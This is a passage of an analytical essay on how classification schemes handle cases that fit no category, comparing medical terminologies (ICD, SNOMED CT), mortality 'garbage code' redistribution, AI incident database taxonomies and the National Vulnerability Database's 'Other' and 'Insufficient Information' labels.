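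Eight years later, Cimino (2006) returned to the list in *In defense of the Desiderata*, responding to a different critic, Barry Smith, one of the three people behind the cystic fibrosis example. Smith wanted terminologies to consist of "universals", meaning kinds that exist in reality, instead of concepts. Cimino argued that a terminology could accommodate both, and added new requirements about a terminology's purpose rather than its structure. This doesn't settle the dispute over residuals, but it moves towards Ingenerf and Giere's view that one can't judge a list without asking what it is for.

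People who record diagnoses in SNOMED CT still use the ICD for statistics. SNOMED International publishes a map from its concepts to ICD-10 for statistical reporting, and the National Library of Medicine's *US Edition* (2026) includes one that links more than 142,000 concepts to the American version of ICD-10. A rare disease with its own SNOMED CT code but no ICD category will presumably be counted under "other specified". The detail stays in the patient's record, much as it would with ICD-11's foundation.

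### What it costs to list everything

According to Lee and colleagues, SNOMED CT had more than 378,000 concepts in December 2025, about 25 times the number of categories in ICD-11's main list. Those concepts had 1.39 million names and other descriptions, and 1.33 million relationships connected them.

A list of this size needs constant work, and SNOMED International now issues a new edition every month. Its *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) records 84 additions to the concepts mapped to ICD-10, 54 retirements and 58 changes to existing maps. Names can also get unwieldy. The National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026) mentions a children's combination vaccine whose name has grown to 264 characters because it has to list every component.

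Keeping to one code per concept is also difficult. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the most common reason for retiring a concept is that it duplicated another, with 38,888 retirements. Ambiguity accounts for another 32,800. Both problems violate the principle that codes and meanings should match one to one, and the editors found them only after the concepts were in the terminology.

Much of the growth comes from combinations. Suppose an AI incident database classifies every incident by 13 types of harm, 24 subdomains of risk and 5 levels of severity. A separate code for every combination would require 13 × 24 × 5 = 1,560 codes, or about one for each of the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents. Adding a fourteenth type of harm would create another 120 codes.

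Some combinations would be nonsense. If "death" is a type of harm and "minor" is a level of severity, the list will contain a code for a minor death. Cimino's medical example is a "compound greenstick fracture of the stapes", an implausible injury to a tiny bone in the middle ear.

The editors could instead add combinations only as cases turn up. This avoids nonsensical combinations such as "minor death", but Cimino warns that adding terms one at a time usually fails to keep up with demand and can leave a vocabulary very detailed in some places and crude in others. Cimino recommends a formal, repeatable method for finding and filling gaps.

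### Combining codes

The usual compromise is postcoordination, describing one case by combining several codes instead of creating a code for each combination. The imaginary AI database would then need only 13 + 24 + 5 = 42 codes. A coder would pick one from each list, and an analyst could count by harm, subdomain or severity without looking at the 1,560 combinations. Adding a fourteenth type of harm would require only one new code.

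ICD-11 does this with strings of codes called clusters. A duodenal ulcer with acute bleeding, for example, is DA63.Z/ME24.90. The slash joins DA63.Z, "duodenal ulcer, unspecified", to ME24.90, "acute gastrointestinal bleeding, not elsewhere classified". Both parts are worded as residuals, so combining codes doesn't eliminate residuals. ICD-11 also has extension codes, which add details such as the part of the body or the medical device involved.

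The components have to be large enough to mean something and to keep that meaning in combination. "White" works as a component of "white conjunctiva", which describes the surface of an eye, but not of "Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome", where White is a person's name. A coding system also has to rule out meaningless combinations. SNOMED CT does this with formal rules, which *ECLed*, a paper on a tool for searching the terminology, describes. Each of more than 120 attributes has a defined set of concepts it can apply to and a defined set of values it can take.

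Combining codes also creates more than one way to record the same thing. Cimino imagines a patient with pneumonia in the lower lobe of the left lung. The vocabulary has no code for this, so the doctor selects "pneumonia" and adds "left lower lobe". A few years later the editors add "left lower lobe pneumonia" as a single concept, and a search for the new code misses the earlier patient. Cimino proposes defining the new concept by its parts, as a pneumonia whose site is the left lower lobe, so that a computer can recognise the two records as equivalent. The editors could not write such a definition for "other pneumonia".

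Postcoordination can't supply a missing component. *Expanding the OMOP common data model to support extracorporeal life support research* describes an attempt to cover the treatment of patients on machines that do the work of the heart or lungs. The team left out candidate concepts that it could build from existing codes, as well as those that were outdated or unlikely to be used. It still had to add 134 concepts in February 2024, and 8 more followed in August.

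Gaps are probably most common where practice is changing. In *Developing a Subset of ICNP® Terminology for NICU and Neonatology Settings*, researchers looked for SNOMED CT equivalents of terms used in the nursing care of newborns. They found no match for 5 of 479 existing terms (about 1%) and 6 of 97 newly proposed terms (about 6%). These numbers are small, and many of the matches may be approximate, but one would expect a vocabulary to lack new terms more often.

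When a nomenclature lacks a concept, the best a coder can do is use a broader one while the editors consider adding it. Having no "other" code may even help, since it gives coders a reason to request the missing concept. But the broader concept then holds unlisted cases and vaguely recorded ones together, as in the merged kidney figures, and sometimes no suitable broader concept exists. If an AI system causes a harm that isn't among the 13 types, none of the 1,560 combinations will describe it. The coder can record the subdomain and the severity, but not the type of harm until the editors add a fourteenth, unless one of the 13 is "other".

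## The case for several taxonomies side by side

A database can use several lists of categories at once. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lets outside groups classify its incidents with their own categories. Its *List of taxonomies* has three entries: a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University; Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which covers the technical side of an incident; and a taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each contributor is responsible for its own taxonomy, and none of the three is the official one.

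Sidhu and colleagues trace this practice to Sean McGregor, who developed the database and argued in 2021 that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. If so, an editor who imposed one classification would be presenting a judgement as a fact. Sidhu and colleagues add that taxonomies can answer different questions, so a database can usefully apply several at once.

### Different answers and different questions

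In October 2020, a Scottish football club broadcast a match with an AI camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed the action. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which sets out CSET's scheme, uses the match as an example of an incident people could disagree about. Some would call it an inconvenience, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and that this distress is a harm.

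CSET's scheme limits such disputes by separating tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as psychological harm. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, but usually not intangible harm. People agree more often about tangible harm, so a count of it depends less on who did the coding.

A case of mistranslation makes the other argument, about different questions, easier to see. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor use the incident to demonstrate GMF in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. They record the system's goal as translation and give two technical causes of the failure, "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

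AIAAIC, the repository that covers controversies as well as incidents, also has a harm taxonomy, described in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). The same incident would probably count as "loss of right to liberty and security" under that taxonomy, a category that includes arbitrary arrest. The GMF labels and the harm label can both be correct, but an engineer studying translation failures needs the former and a civil liberties group needs the latter.

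The arrest is a better argument for several taxonomies than the football match. In the football case, people who disagree about whether distress counts as harm are answering the same question, so a clearer definition might settle the disagreement. A second taxonomy would only record it. But a list of technical failures would not be useful for counting wrongful arrests, however clearly its categories were defined.

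Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, so a group with a new question would find it easier to get a taxonomy accepted than a group with a rival answer to an old question. The policy also calls for definitions clear enough to resolve disputes about classification, a manageable number of categories, and documentation of how the contributors arrived at those categories. It does not require a taxonomy to have a place for every incident or to include a residual category.

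Sidhu and colleagues consider differences between taxonomies less of a problem than differences between definitions. A legal definition of an incident determines who has to report what, so somebody must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions, whereas two taxonomies can coexist. But classification can also affect legal duties. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Because the category of harm sets the deadline, a company and a regulator that classified the same event differently could disagree about whether the report was late.

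### Labels for part of the database

A taxonomy that AIID hosts may have been applied to only a minority of its incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database. Paeth and colleagues report that earlier, when AIID had just over 750 incidents, 214 of them (about 29%) had CSET classifications and 188 (about 25%) had GMF ones.

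The gaps matter most for questions that need two taxonomies at once, such as which technical failures tend to cause physical injury. If the CSET and GMF annotators had picked their incidents at random, only about 54 incidents would have both sets of labels. The largest possible overlap is 188 incidents.

Much of the difficulty is labour. Pittaras and McGregor put the coding time at 20 to 30 minutes per incident while annotators were still inventing GMF labels, and at 3 to 5 minutes once suitable labels existed. At the faster rate, one person would need between 80 and 133 hours to code 1,600 incidents. That is manageable, but somebody has to do it for every taxonomy and keep coding new incidents as they arrive. AIID's policy is to give preference to contributors who intend to keep their coding current. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code incidents, which avoids most of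 this work.

### What happens to a harm that fits nothing

Several taxonomies could in principle fill gaps in one another, since an incident that fits no category in one may fit a category in another. But each taxonomy still needs a way to handle incidents that fit none of its categories, and the taxonomies differ a good deal.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues designed the MIT AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies to sort 1,612 risks that they had extracted from 65 documents (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The MIT tracker now applies both to incidents. The causal taxonomy records who or what caused a risk, whether anyone intended it and when it arises. The domain taxonomy divides the seven domains described earlier into 24 subdomains. The tracker also rates the severity of harm on a scale that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains.

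*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent scheme. It catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and with permissions that people give them. The events include security researchers' demonstrations as well as real harm.

| Scheme | Labels per incident | A case that fits no category | Missing information | Outside the scheme |
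|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Several | "Other", under both tangible and intangible harm | Left to each adapted version | Harm with no direct link to an AI system |
| GMF | Several | Annotator creates a new tag | "Potential" marks a likely label | No label |
| MIT causal taxonomy | One for each of three questions | "Other" | Usually "Other" as well | Left uncoded |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One | The closest subdomain | No label | No label |
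| MIT tracker's harm ratings | One rating in each of 13 categories | No separate place | "Negligible" if no harm of that type is reported | Diffuse harms not captured |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Several | No "other" among the nine harm types | No label | No label |
| Agent Incident Registry | Several in some fields | "Other" | "Unknown" | "Out of scope" |

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is hard to fit into this table because it removes events that don't fit its definitions before coding. Kumar and colleagues list its main coded fields as harm, severity, stakeholders and geography. Before this coding, a language model discards anything outside the OECD's definitions, which accept only certain kinds of harm. An event with some other kind of harm should therefore be discarded, along with stories that involve no harm, before a coder could call it "other".

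CSET's scheme has the most conventional residual categories. Hoffmann and Frase include "other" because new types of harm keep emerging, and they encourage organisations to add their own categories. A vehicle depot that uses AI to schedule repairs, for example, might treat lost time as a tangible harm. For AIID, CSET singled out three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. It left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions. A leaked medical record therefore fits a specific category in the general framework but not in the AIID version.

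AIAAIC's taxonomy has nine harm types, divided into 69 specific harms. Abercrombie and colleagues call the nine types "reasonably comprehensive" but say they will almost certainly have to add more. Until they do, a coder with an unfamiliar harm could probably use "breach of ethics/values/norms", which covers any actual or perceived departure from a society's values. That is close to an "other" category, and new harms coded there would be difficult to separate from ordinary breaches of ethics.

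Risks that don't fit a taxonomy can show which categories it lacks, as they did for the MIT domain taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues first tried to code their risks with an existing list of six areas of risk from language models. Many didn't fit, and the most common of these included system failures and security vulnerabilities. The team used the risks that didn't fit to add categories, including a seventh domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which now holds 26% of the risks, more than any other. But the finished taxonomy has no residual category for future risks that don't fit. The team coded a risk that spanned several domains under the most relevant one.

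### New tags and likely causes

GMF has no "other" category because it has no fixed list. If no tag describes a failure, the annotator writes a new tag with a short definition. This is close to the nomenclature position and is attractive for the same reason, which is that a new kind of failure gets its own name on the day somebody codes it.

Missing information is a bigger problem for GMF, since news stories rarely explain why a system failed. The annotators infer a cause and mark each label as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than not in their judgement). They link the label to a passage in the reports and write down their reasoning. Pittaras and McGregor found that 49% of the labels in the first 41 incidents were known and the rest were potential.

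An ICD coder who doesn't know the cause would use "unspecified" and record no guess. "Potential" preserves an expert's guess, which is more useful to an engineer looking for things to test. But the guesses aren't independent, because annotators look for a likely cause by checking the causes listed for earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal. If the first few translation failures have "limited training data" as a potential cause, later ones will probably get it too, and the label could become common without anyone ever confirming it. It would therefore be better to count known causes separately from potential ones.

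An incident can also have several labels, so a count of labels is not a count of incidents. The 41 incidents had an average of 3.78 failure causes each, or about 155 in all. In a chart of those causes, an incident with six would have six times the weight of an incident with one.

### What "Other" means in the MIT causal taxonomy

At first, the MIT causal taxonomy looks more like the ICD, because each of its three questions has a residual answer. Slattery and colleagues give these definitions and shares.

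| Question | Main answers | What "Other" includes | Share coded "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: what caused the risk? | Human 39%, AI 41% | Some other cause, or an ambiguous one | 20% |
| Intent: did the outcome match a goal? | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35% | Intent not clear, or both | 31% |
| Timing: when does the risk arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | Time not clear, or both | 25% |

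For the entity question, "Other" covers both risks from some third kind of cause and risks whose cause the document leaves vague. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's current web page, still defines the category as "some other reason or ambiguous".

Intent and timing are slightly different because they leave hardly any room for a third option. An outcome, for example, is either intended or not. When a condition must be either congenital or acquired, WHO provides an "unspecified" category but no "other". By that standard, MIT's "Other" for intent is mostly a misnamed "unspecified" category.

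The "Other" category for timing also includes risks that arise both before and after deployment, such as the large energy needs of generative models, which one document mentions. Another document mentions "resilience against adversarial attacks" without giving a time, and that risk also gets "Other". Clearer wording would help only with the adversarial attacks, because the energy risk needed a category for "both".

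The shares describe risks as documents present them, and may be quite different for incidents. A document can discuss energy use in general, whereas an incident usually happens at a particular time. The percentages also leave out 222 of the 1,612 risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded 135 because they had too little information to code, and 87 because they didn't meet the team's definition of a risk. So the team separated missing information from material that didn't belong when it removed whole entries, but not within the three questions. About 7% of the coded risks, or nearly 100, are "Other" on all three, so an analyst can't tell whether their causes were unusual, mixed or unstated.

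### No harm, little harm and no report

The MIT tracker's harm ratings have a similar problem in their lowest level. The tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

The "Negligible" level for physical harm combines small harm, no harm and no information. The patient whose AI scribe falsely recorded a drug habit had no reported physical injury, so her incident should get this rating. A passenger slightly bruised by a driverless taxi might get it too, as might someone whose injury the newspaper didn't mention.

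This barely affects a count of the most severe incidents, but it would make an average almost meaningless. With 1,600 incidents and 13 categories, the tracker has 20,800 ratings. If every incident involved two reported types of harm, 17,600 of the ratings (about 85%) would be "Negligible" however bad those two harms were.

The consequences are worse for a harm that nobody anticipated. If it fell outside all 13 categories, the incident would presumably be rated "Negligible" 13 times, like an event that hurt nobody. A vague "other" category would at least show that some harm had occurred.

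### "Out of scope" as a third label

Of the schemes compared, only the Agent Incident Registry has separate labels for cases that have no category, cases with missing information and cases outside its scope.

In the field for how an event began, for instance, Kumar and colleagues sort the beginnings into eight families, including "other", which contains 113 of them. The registry keeps the more detailed original wording beside the family, so somebody could later search those 113 for a new family.

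Coders use "unknown" for facts that the source doesn't establish. If a report doesn't mention a safeguard, the coder must not conclude that there wasn't one. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how well safeguards worked. The field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record, so it has yielded no information, but the code makes that gap visible.

The curators matched the records to ten security risks for software agents listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. They gave at least one of the ten codes to 451 records and marked the other 36 "out of scope". Most of the 36 are failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI, presumably including driverless vehicles.

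If the curators had put those 36 records under "other", 7% of cases would have seemed to need a new category, and OWASP might have felt pressure to add misread road signs to a list about software agents. Blank fields would have suggested that nobody had coded the records yet. An out-of-scope case needs a different taxonomy rather than a new category or a better report.

Databases with several taxonomies especially need this label, because a specialised taxonomy rarely covers everything the database admits. In 2017, for example, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. AIID lists the crash as Incident 31, but Hoffmann and Frase don't count it as AI harm because the train's AI played no part in it. The label "other" would wrongly mark the crash as an unusual kind of AI harm, and "unspecified" would wrongly mark it as a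 badly documented one.

The out-of-scope label can be abused, because any taxonomy can achieve complete coverage if its users declare every awkward case out of scope. All 451 in-scope records in the registry have a code, but 175 got theirs only from written rules, and Kumar and colleagues warn that coverage does not prove the codes are right. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Deciding whether a case is in scope before looking for a category would help, provided the decision depends on the kind of system involved and not on whether a code fits.

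### A total that several databases can share

The main drawback of keeping several taxonomies arises when someone wants one number from several databases. Suppose a legislator asks how many AI incidents last year involved a loss of privacy. AIAAIC's taxonomy puts "privacy loss" for individuals under human rights and "confidentiality loss" for sensitive documents under financial and business harm. The MIT domain taxonomy has a single subdomain for compromised privacy, which covers both personal data and confidential intellectual property.

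In an invented example, one database uses AIAAIC's labels and has 30 incidents of privacy loss and 10 of confidentiality loss. Another uses MIT's broader subdomain and has 50 incidents. If no incident has both AIAAIC labels and no event is in both databases, the total for the broader category is 90. But the legislator asked about individuals, and any number of the 50 might involve only company secrets, so the answer could be anywhere from 30 to 80.

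Defenders of keeping several taxonomies can reply that a mapping, which lists the matching categories in two schemes, would supply the total. Hoffmann and Frase designed CSET's framework partly for this purpose. Organisations can adapt the framework, and if they document which parts they kept and how they defined them, analysts can map the versions to one another or to the common core. Under AIID's policy, categories should also have unique identifiers, though a taxonomy should only "ideally" be mappable to the others.

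Mappings work well from narrow categories to broad ones, as they did for the total of 90. They can't recover a distinction that one database never recorded, and they are of little use for "other", because its contents might belong almost anywhere on the second list.

Taxonomies can also use the same word for different things. In GMF, "potential" means that a label is likely but unconfirmed. In AIAAIC's taxonomy, a "potential" harm is reasonably likely to occur, but no source reports that it has. Matching the two by name would combine uncertainty about causes with harms that may never happen.

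The databases also include different incidents. Hoffmann and Frase point out that AIID and AIAAIC both show steep growth but have substantially different totals. The same event may also appear in both. Of the 602 candidate records that Kumar and colleagues gathered from 17 kinds of source, 115 (19%) were duplicates. A shared total would require matching events as well as categories.

The databases could also recode the incidents instead of translating the codes. AIID keeps the original reports, so anyone can apply a new taxonomy to old incidents, as the MIT tracker does. This avoids the loss of distinctions, at least where the reports contain the necessary facts.

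Mapping and recoding both require the databases to agree on a common set of categories. For the total to be right, that set would have to be a statistical classification, with a place for incidents that fit nothing else. The specialised taxonomies can continue beside it, but they can't replace it for a shared count.

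## Do residual categories keep information or hide it?

A residual category keeps every case in the total, but if enough cases end up there, little besides the total is useful. Public health researchers have measured how often deaths end up in such categories. They have also tried to work out what the people with vague codes died of, which is a fair test of how much information the codes kept.

### Codes that can't be the underlying cause

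In mortality statistics, a garbage code is a code too vague or otherwise unsuitable to be the underlying cause of death. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates how much death and illness each disease causes worldwide, keeps a list of these codes. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes several kinds. Senility is on the list because nobody can die of it, and back pain because it is a symptom. Heart failure and sepsis are on the list because they come late in the chain of events leading to death, after the disease or injury that started it. Other codes are imprecise, such as cancer with no site recorded.

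Garbage codes and residual categories therefore only partly overlap. "Unspecified stroke" is both. Heart failure is a garbage code but not a residual category, because it is a distinct condition that any nomenclature would list. Giving every concept its own code wouldn't solve this problem, because the doctor has used a valid term but recorded the wrong event.

The GBD study sorts garbage codes into four classes by how much they leave open.

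| Class | What the code leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the cause was an infection or similar condition, a non-communicable disease or an injury | Sepsis |
| 2 | Which cause within one of those three groups | Unspecified unintentional injury |
| 3 | Which disease within a narrower group | Cancer with an ill-defined site |
| 4 | Which type of a single disease | Unspecified stroke |

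How much a vague code hides depends on what the reader needs to know. A class 1 code does not help a health ministry choose between vaccines and road safety. A class 4 code does no harm in a table with a single line for stroke, but it is useless for comparing strokes caused by clots with strokes caused by bleeding.

### How common they are

In 2015, or the nearest year with data, classes 1 and 2 together accounted for between 3.7% and 67.3% of registered deaths, depending on the country. Johnson and colleagues found that the share tends to be lower in places with higher incomes and more education. The share was 16.9% across all the ICD-9 and ICD-10 death records in the study, and the yearly figure stayed between 13.5% and 18.4% from 1980 to 2019.

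These countries used the same classification, or two neighbouring revisions of it, so the classification can't explain much of the gap between 3.7% and 67.3%. Training, diagnostic equipment and the time doctors spend on death certificates probably explain more.

Rich countries also record many deaths with vague causes. In Germany, 240,802 of the 932,269 deaths in 2017 (26%) had ill-defined causes, according to *Redistributing ill-defined causes of death* (Wengler, Gruhl and colleagues, 2021). This figure includes codes that are only slightly vague, such as unspecified stroke, so it isn't comparable with the range above. It also depends on which list of ill-defined codes is used. WHO's list, which is different, gave 15.6% for Germany in 2015. Some experts think sepsis can be a legitimate underlying cause of at least some deaths, and would not count those deaths as ill-defined.

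Rio de Janeiro state has had a worse problem for longer. Carvalho (2026), in *Garbage codes as the underlying cause of death*, examined 3.4 million deaths from 1998 to 2023 and found that 44.4% were assigned a garbage code from one of the four classes. The share was 48.0% in the first year and 46.3% in the last. It dropped to 38.1% in 2021, perhaps because officials investigated deaths more strictly during the pandemic and because Covid-19 is a specific cause. But Carvalho warns that doctors may sometimes have put Covid-19 ahead of an underlying chronic disease. Vague codes can therefore become less common because records improve or because some doubtful cases are given a popular specific code.

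A residual category can also hide more about some groups than others. In Rio, garbage codes appeared on 53.2% of deaths at age 80 or over, but on only 16.6% of deaths in the first year of life, which officials must investigate by law. The figure was 28.6% for deaths on public roads, which forensic doctors usually examine. After adjusting for age, sex, place of death, region and year, Carvalho found that garbage codes were 17% more common for Black people than for White people.

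### Sharing out the vague deaths

The GBD study reassigns garbage-coded deaths to plausible underlying causes instead of leaving them in a category of their own. This process is called redistribution. The simplest method, proportional redistribution, divides garbage-coded deaths among causes in the same proportions as the well-recorded deaths. Johnson and colleagues used it for 39.6% of garbage-coded deaths.

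Suppose a region registers 1,000 deaths, of which 400 are from cause A, 240 from B, 100 from C, and 260 are ill-defined. Cause A accounts for 54.1% of the 740 deaths with a defined cause, so it receives 54.1% of the 260 ill-defined deaths, or about 141. B receives about 84 and C about 35.

| Cause | As recorded | After proportional redistribution | One possible truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 541 | 440 |
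| B | 240 | 324 | 260 |
| C | 100 | 135 | 300 |
| Ill-defined | 260 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third column adds only an assumption to the second, though it looks more complete. The method assumes that doctors record every cause vaguely at the same rate, here 26%, so C's share of all deaths after the calculation is the same 13.5% as its share of the well-recorded deaths before it.

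The last column drops that assumption. Suppose C is hard to diagnose, and 200 of the 260 vague deaths were due to it, 40 to A and 20 to B. Then C killed 300 people, more than B did, and doctors recorded two-thirds of those deaths vaguely. Redistribution gives C 135 deaths and ranks it last. A ministry that funded research in proportion to these figures would give C less than half of what its true death toll warrants.

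Both cases produce the same recorded figures, so without outside information we can say only that C caused between 100 and 360 deaths.

Johnson and colleagues call the assumption strong, and the Rio figures give some reason to doubt it. If forensic doctors examine most deaths from violence and accidents, those deaths are less likely to get a vague code than deaths from a slow illness at home. Researchers reduce the problem by redistributing vaguely coded deaths separately within each age group, sex and region, so that those of 80-year-olds follow the pattern of other 80-year-olds. This doesn't help when one disease is harder to identify than another in patients of the same age.

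The uncertainty intervals for such estimates don't account for this problem either. Wengler and colleagues assign each ill-defined death at random 1,000 times, using the recorded proportions as probabilities, and take the lowest and highest totals. In the example, this would put C between roughly 115 and 155 deaths. The interval is narrow and far from 300 because all 1,000 draws rely on the same assumption.

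### Using what else the record contains

Better methods use more information. A death certificate usually lists several conditions, and for 32.2% of garbage-coded deaths Johnson and colleagues relied on certificates that preserve all of them. Many certificates, for example, give a proper underlying cause, such as pneumonia, and list sepsis as a later step. The researchers used these to estimate how often each disease leads to sepsis, then used that pattern to reassign deaths for which sepsis is the only cause in the statistics. The method is partly circular because it also uses the study's own earlier estimates of how many people die of each disease.

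This method can't work for class 4 codes, because no doctor writes both "unspecified stroke" and the specific type on one certificate. For some of these codes, researchers compare places and years with many vaguely coded deaths to those with few. If deaths from one specific cause are much more common wherever vague codes are rare, that cause probably accounts for most of the vaguely coded deaths elsewhere. The researchers also have to adjust for other differences between places that affect how many people die of each cause.

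Germany's national statistics keep only one cause per death, even when doctors have written down other conditions. Wengler and colleagues therefore had to use the proportional method and couldn't check its main assumption. This is a practical argument for ICD-11's advice to store the original wording and a detailed identifier along with the code.

### What redistribution did to German stroke and diabetes

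Reassigning deaths from vague codes to specific causes raised Germany's count of stroke deaths in 2017 from 30,975 to 65,218. The count of diabetes deaths roughly tripled, rising 224% for women and 217% for men, and the count of deaths from lower respiratory infections rose more than tenfold. On these figures, ignoring the vague codes would have meant badly underestimating all three.

But most of the added stroke deaths, about 24,500, came from the code for unspecified stroke, so doctors had already identified them as strokes. The "before" figure leaves them out because that code doesn't count as a valid cause in the GBD study. Simply adding up every stroke code would have given about 55,500 deaths. The remaining 9,700 or so added deaths came from codes without any mention of stroke, including about 4,400 from heart failure. Unspecified diabetes was likewise the largest source of the added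 diabetes deaths.

This is good evidence that the ICD is right to put an "unspecified" category under each heading. A death coded as "stroke, unspecified" is still recorded as a stroke, even though the type is missing. If the ICD had only one general category for unclear deaths, those 24,500 deaths would have been grouped with deaths from senility and unknown causes, and researchers would have had to guess the cause of every one.

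Recording heart failure as the cause of death is closer to a real loss of information. It was the recorded cause of 39,300 German deaths, which Wengler and colleagues redistributed across the whole classification. They assigned about 22,800 to cardiovascular diseases, 6,000 to cancers and 4,300 to diabetes and kidney diseases. These are estimates of how many people died of each disease, and they can't be used to tell which of the 39,300 people had cancer.

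Vague codes can also distort comparisons within a country. The share of deaths with ill-defined codes ranged from 14% to 36% across German regions in 2015. Reassigning these deaths to specific causes more than doubled the count of ischaemic heart disease deaths among older men in the region with the highest share, but added only 10% in the region with the lowest. Regional differences in the original figures therefore partly reflected how carefully doctors and coders worked.

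Redistribution and a few related corrections moved opioid use disorders from 141st to 16th among causes of death in the United States for 2015. Even a rough estimate is more useful than a table that ranks them 141st. The Netherlands nevertheless uses its cause-of-death statistics without adjustment, so that readers don't face two competing official numbers. Either policy is defensible if the original counts stay available, because anyone who disagrees with the assumptions behind an adjustment can then undo it.

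### Poor records and poor lists

A large "unspecified" category usually means the records lack detail, while a large "other specified" category usually means the list of categories is poor, or at least shorter than its users need.

Nyondo, Msigwa and colleagues (2021), in *Improving quality of medical certification of causes of death in health facilities*, assessed 155,461 certified deaths in Tanzania from 2014 to 2018 and judged only 52% of the codes fully usable for health policy. In their breakdown of the unusable codes, an average of 58.9% were insufficiently specified, such as cancer without a site, and most of the rest named an intermediate step such as heart failure. The study's overall figures don't quite match this breakdown. They put insufficiently specified codes at 17% of deaths and other unusable codes at 25%, which would make insufficiently specified codes about 40% of the unusable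 ones, still a large share.

In 2018 the health ministry began training clinicians in one region, Iringa, to fill in death certificates. It trained 524 of them, reviewed data quality and introduced new software with a longer list of causes. The share of certified deaths with a usable code rose from 48% to 65% within a year, and the number of different codes in use went from 110 to 482. The ministry changed the training and the list together, and Nyondo and colleagues had no comparison region, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

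The Iringa results also complicate WHO's rule against offering people a list of causes to choose from. The new software had a drop-down list of 6,265 conditions, and the data still seemed to improve. But the study measured whether codes were usable, not whether they were right. A hurried clerk who picks a plausible disease from a menu produces a usable code even if the disease is wrong, so some of the improvement could be false precision.

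The eating disorder diagnoses in DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, are an example of a poor list. The manual had two main specific diagnoses, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa, and a residual called "eating disorder not otherwise specified". At many outpatient clinics the residual was the most common of the three, often covering half the patients or more. Clinicians had generally interviewed these patients at length, so more careful notes would have made little difference. Many of them binged regularly without the vomiting or fasting that bulimia required. Others just missed a threshold, for instance by bingeing once a week when the manual required twice.

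A count of anorexia and bulimia alone would have missed a large share of the people seeking treatment. The residual category kept them in the total, and its size strongly suggested that the manual's categories didn't match the patients. DSM-5, published in 2013, gave binge-eating disorder its own category and relaxed some diagnostic thresholds. It also replaced "not otherwise specified" with separate "other specified" and "unspecified" diagnoses, much like the ICD's.

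The two signs aren't perfectly reliable. An "other" category may be large because it holds hundreds of rare conditions, none of which needs its own category. Coders also don't always use the labels as intended. In Rio, 47,548 deaths had the code for "other specified cerebrovascular diseases", which Carvalho, following the GBD study, counts as a garbage code. The code is meant for diseases that somebody has specified, but coders seem to use it for deaths about which the statistics record little more than a problem with the blood vessels of the brain. So somebody has to read a sample of the cases before deciding what to fix.

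Separate labels at least tell that person where to start, which a combined label like the MIT causal taxonomy's "Other" can't do.

### Two labels in a vulnerability database

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is closer to an AI incident database than a death register is. It records publicly reported security flaws in software, and its analysts give each flaw a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the MITRE Corporation maintains. The analysts use only part of the catalogue and have two labels for flaws they can't place. NVD defines "Other" as a type that this part doesn't cover, and "Insufficient Information" as a flaw whose details are unknown or unspecified.

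Insufficient information is common because companies often describe what an attacker could do without explaining the mistake in the code. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* for its 2022 ranking of software weaknesses gives the example of a program that crashes when someone enters a very long input. At least four different mistakes, each with its own type, could cause that crash. An entry that mentions only the crash leaves out the underlying cause, much like a death certificate that mentions only heart failure. *Predicting Missing Information of Key Aspects in Vulnerability Reports*, a 2020 analysis of such descriptions, found that over 94% gave the impact of a flaw but only about 15.2% gave a specific root cause.

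The two labels together covered 15.1% of the vulnerabilities published in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Cryptographic Keywords in NVD* (Stanek, 2024). For insufficient information alone, MITRE counted at least 2,507 cases among 37,899 records from 2020 and 2021, or 6.6%.

The balance has probably shifted from "Other" towards "Insufficient Information". The NVD originally used only 19 types and greatly expanded the selection in July 2016, according to its notice about a later update. "Other" was very common in the early records, which Open Source Security (2020) attributes to the catalogue not existing yet. In descriptions of vulnerabilities from 2023 and 2024, Stanek found 413 matches for cryptographic terms in records labelled "Insufficient Information" and 114 in records labelled "Other". The sample is small and specialised, and one record can contain several terms. Still, the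 result is what one would expect after the list grew and the reports improved little.

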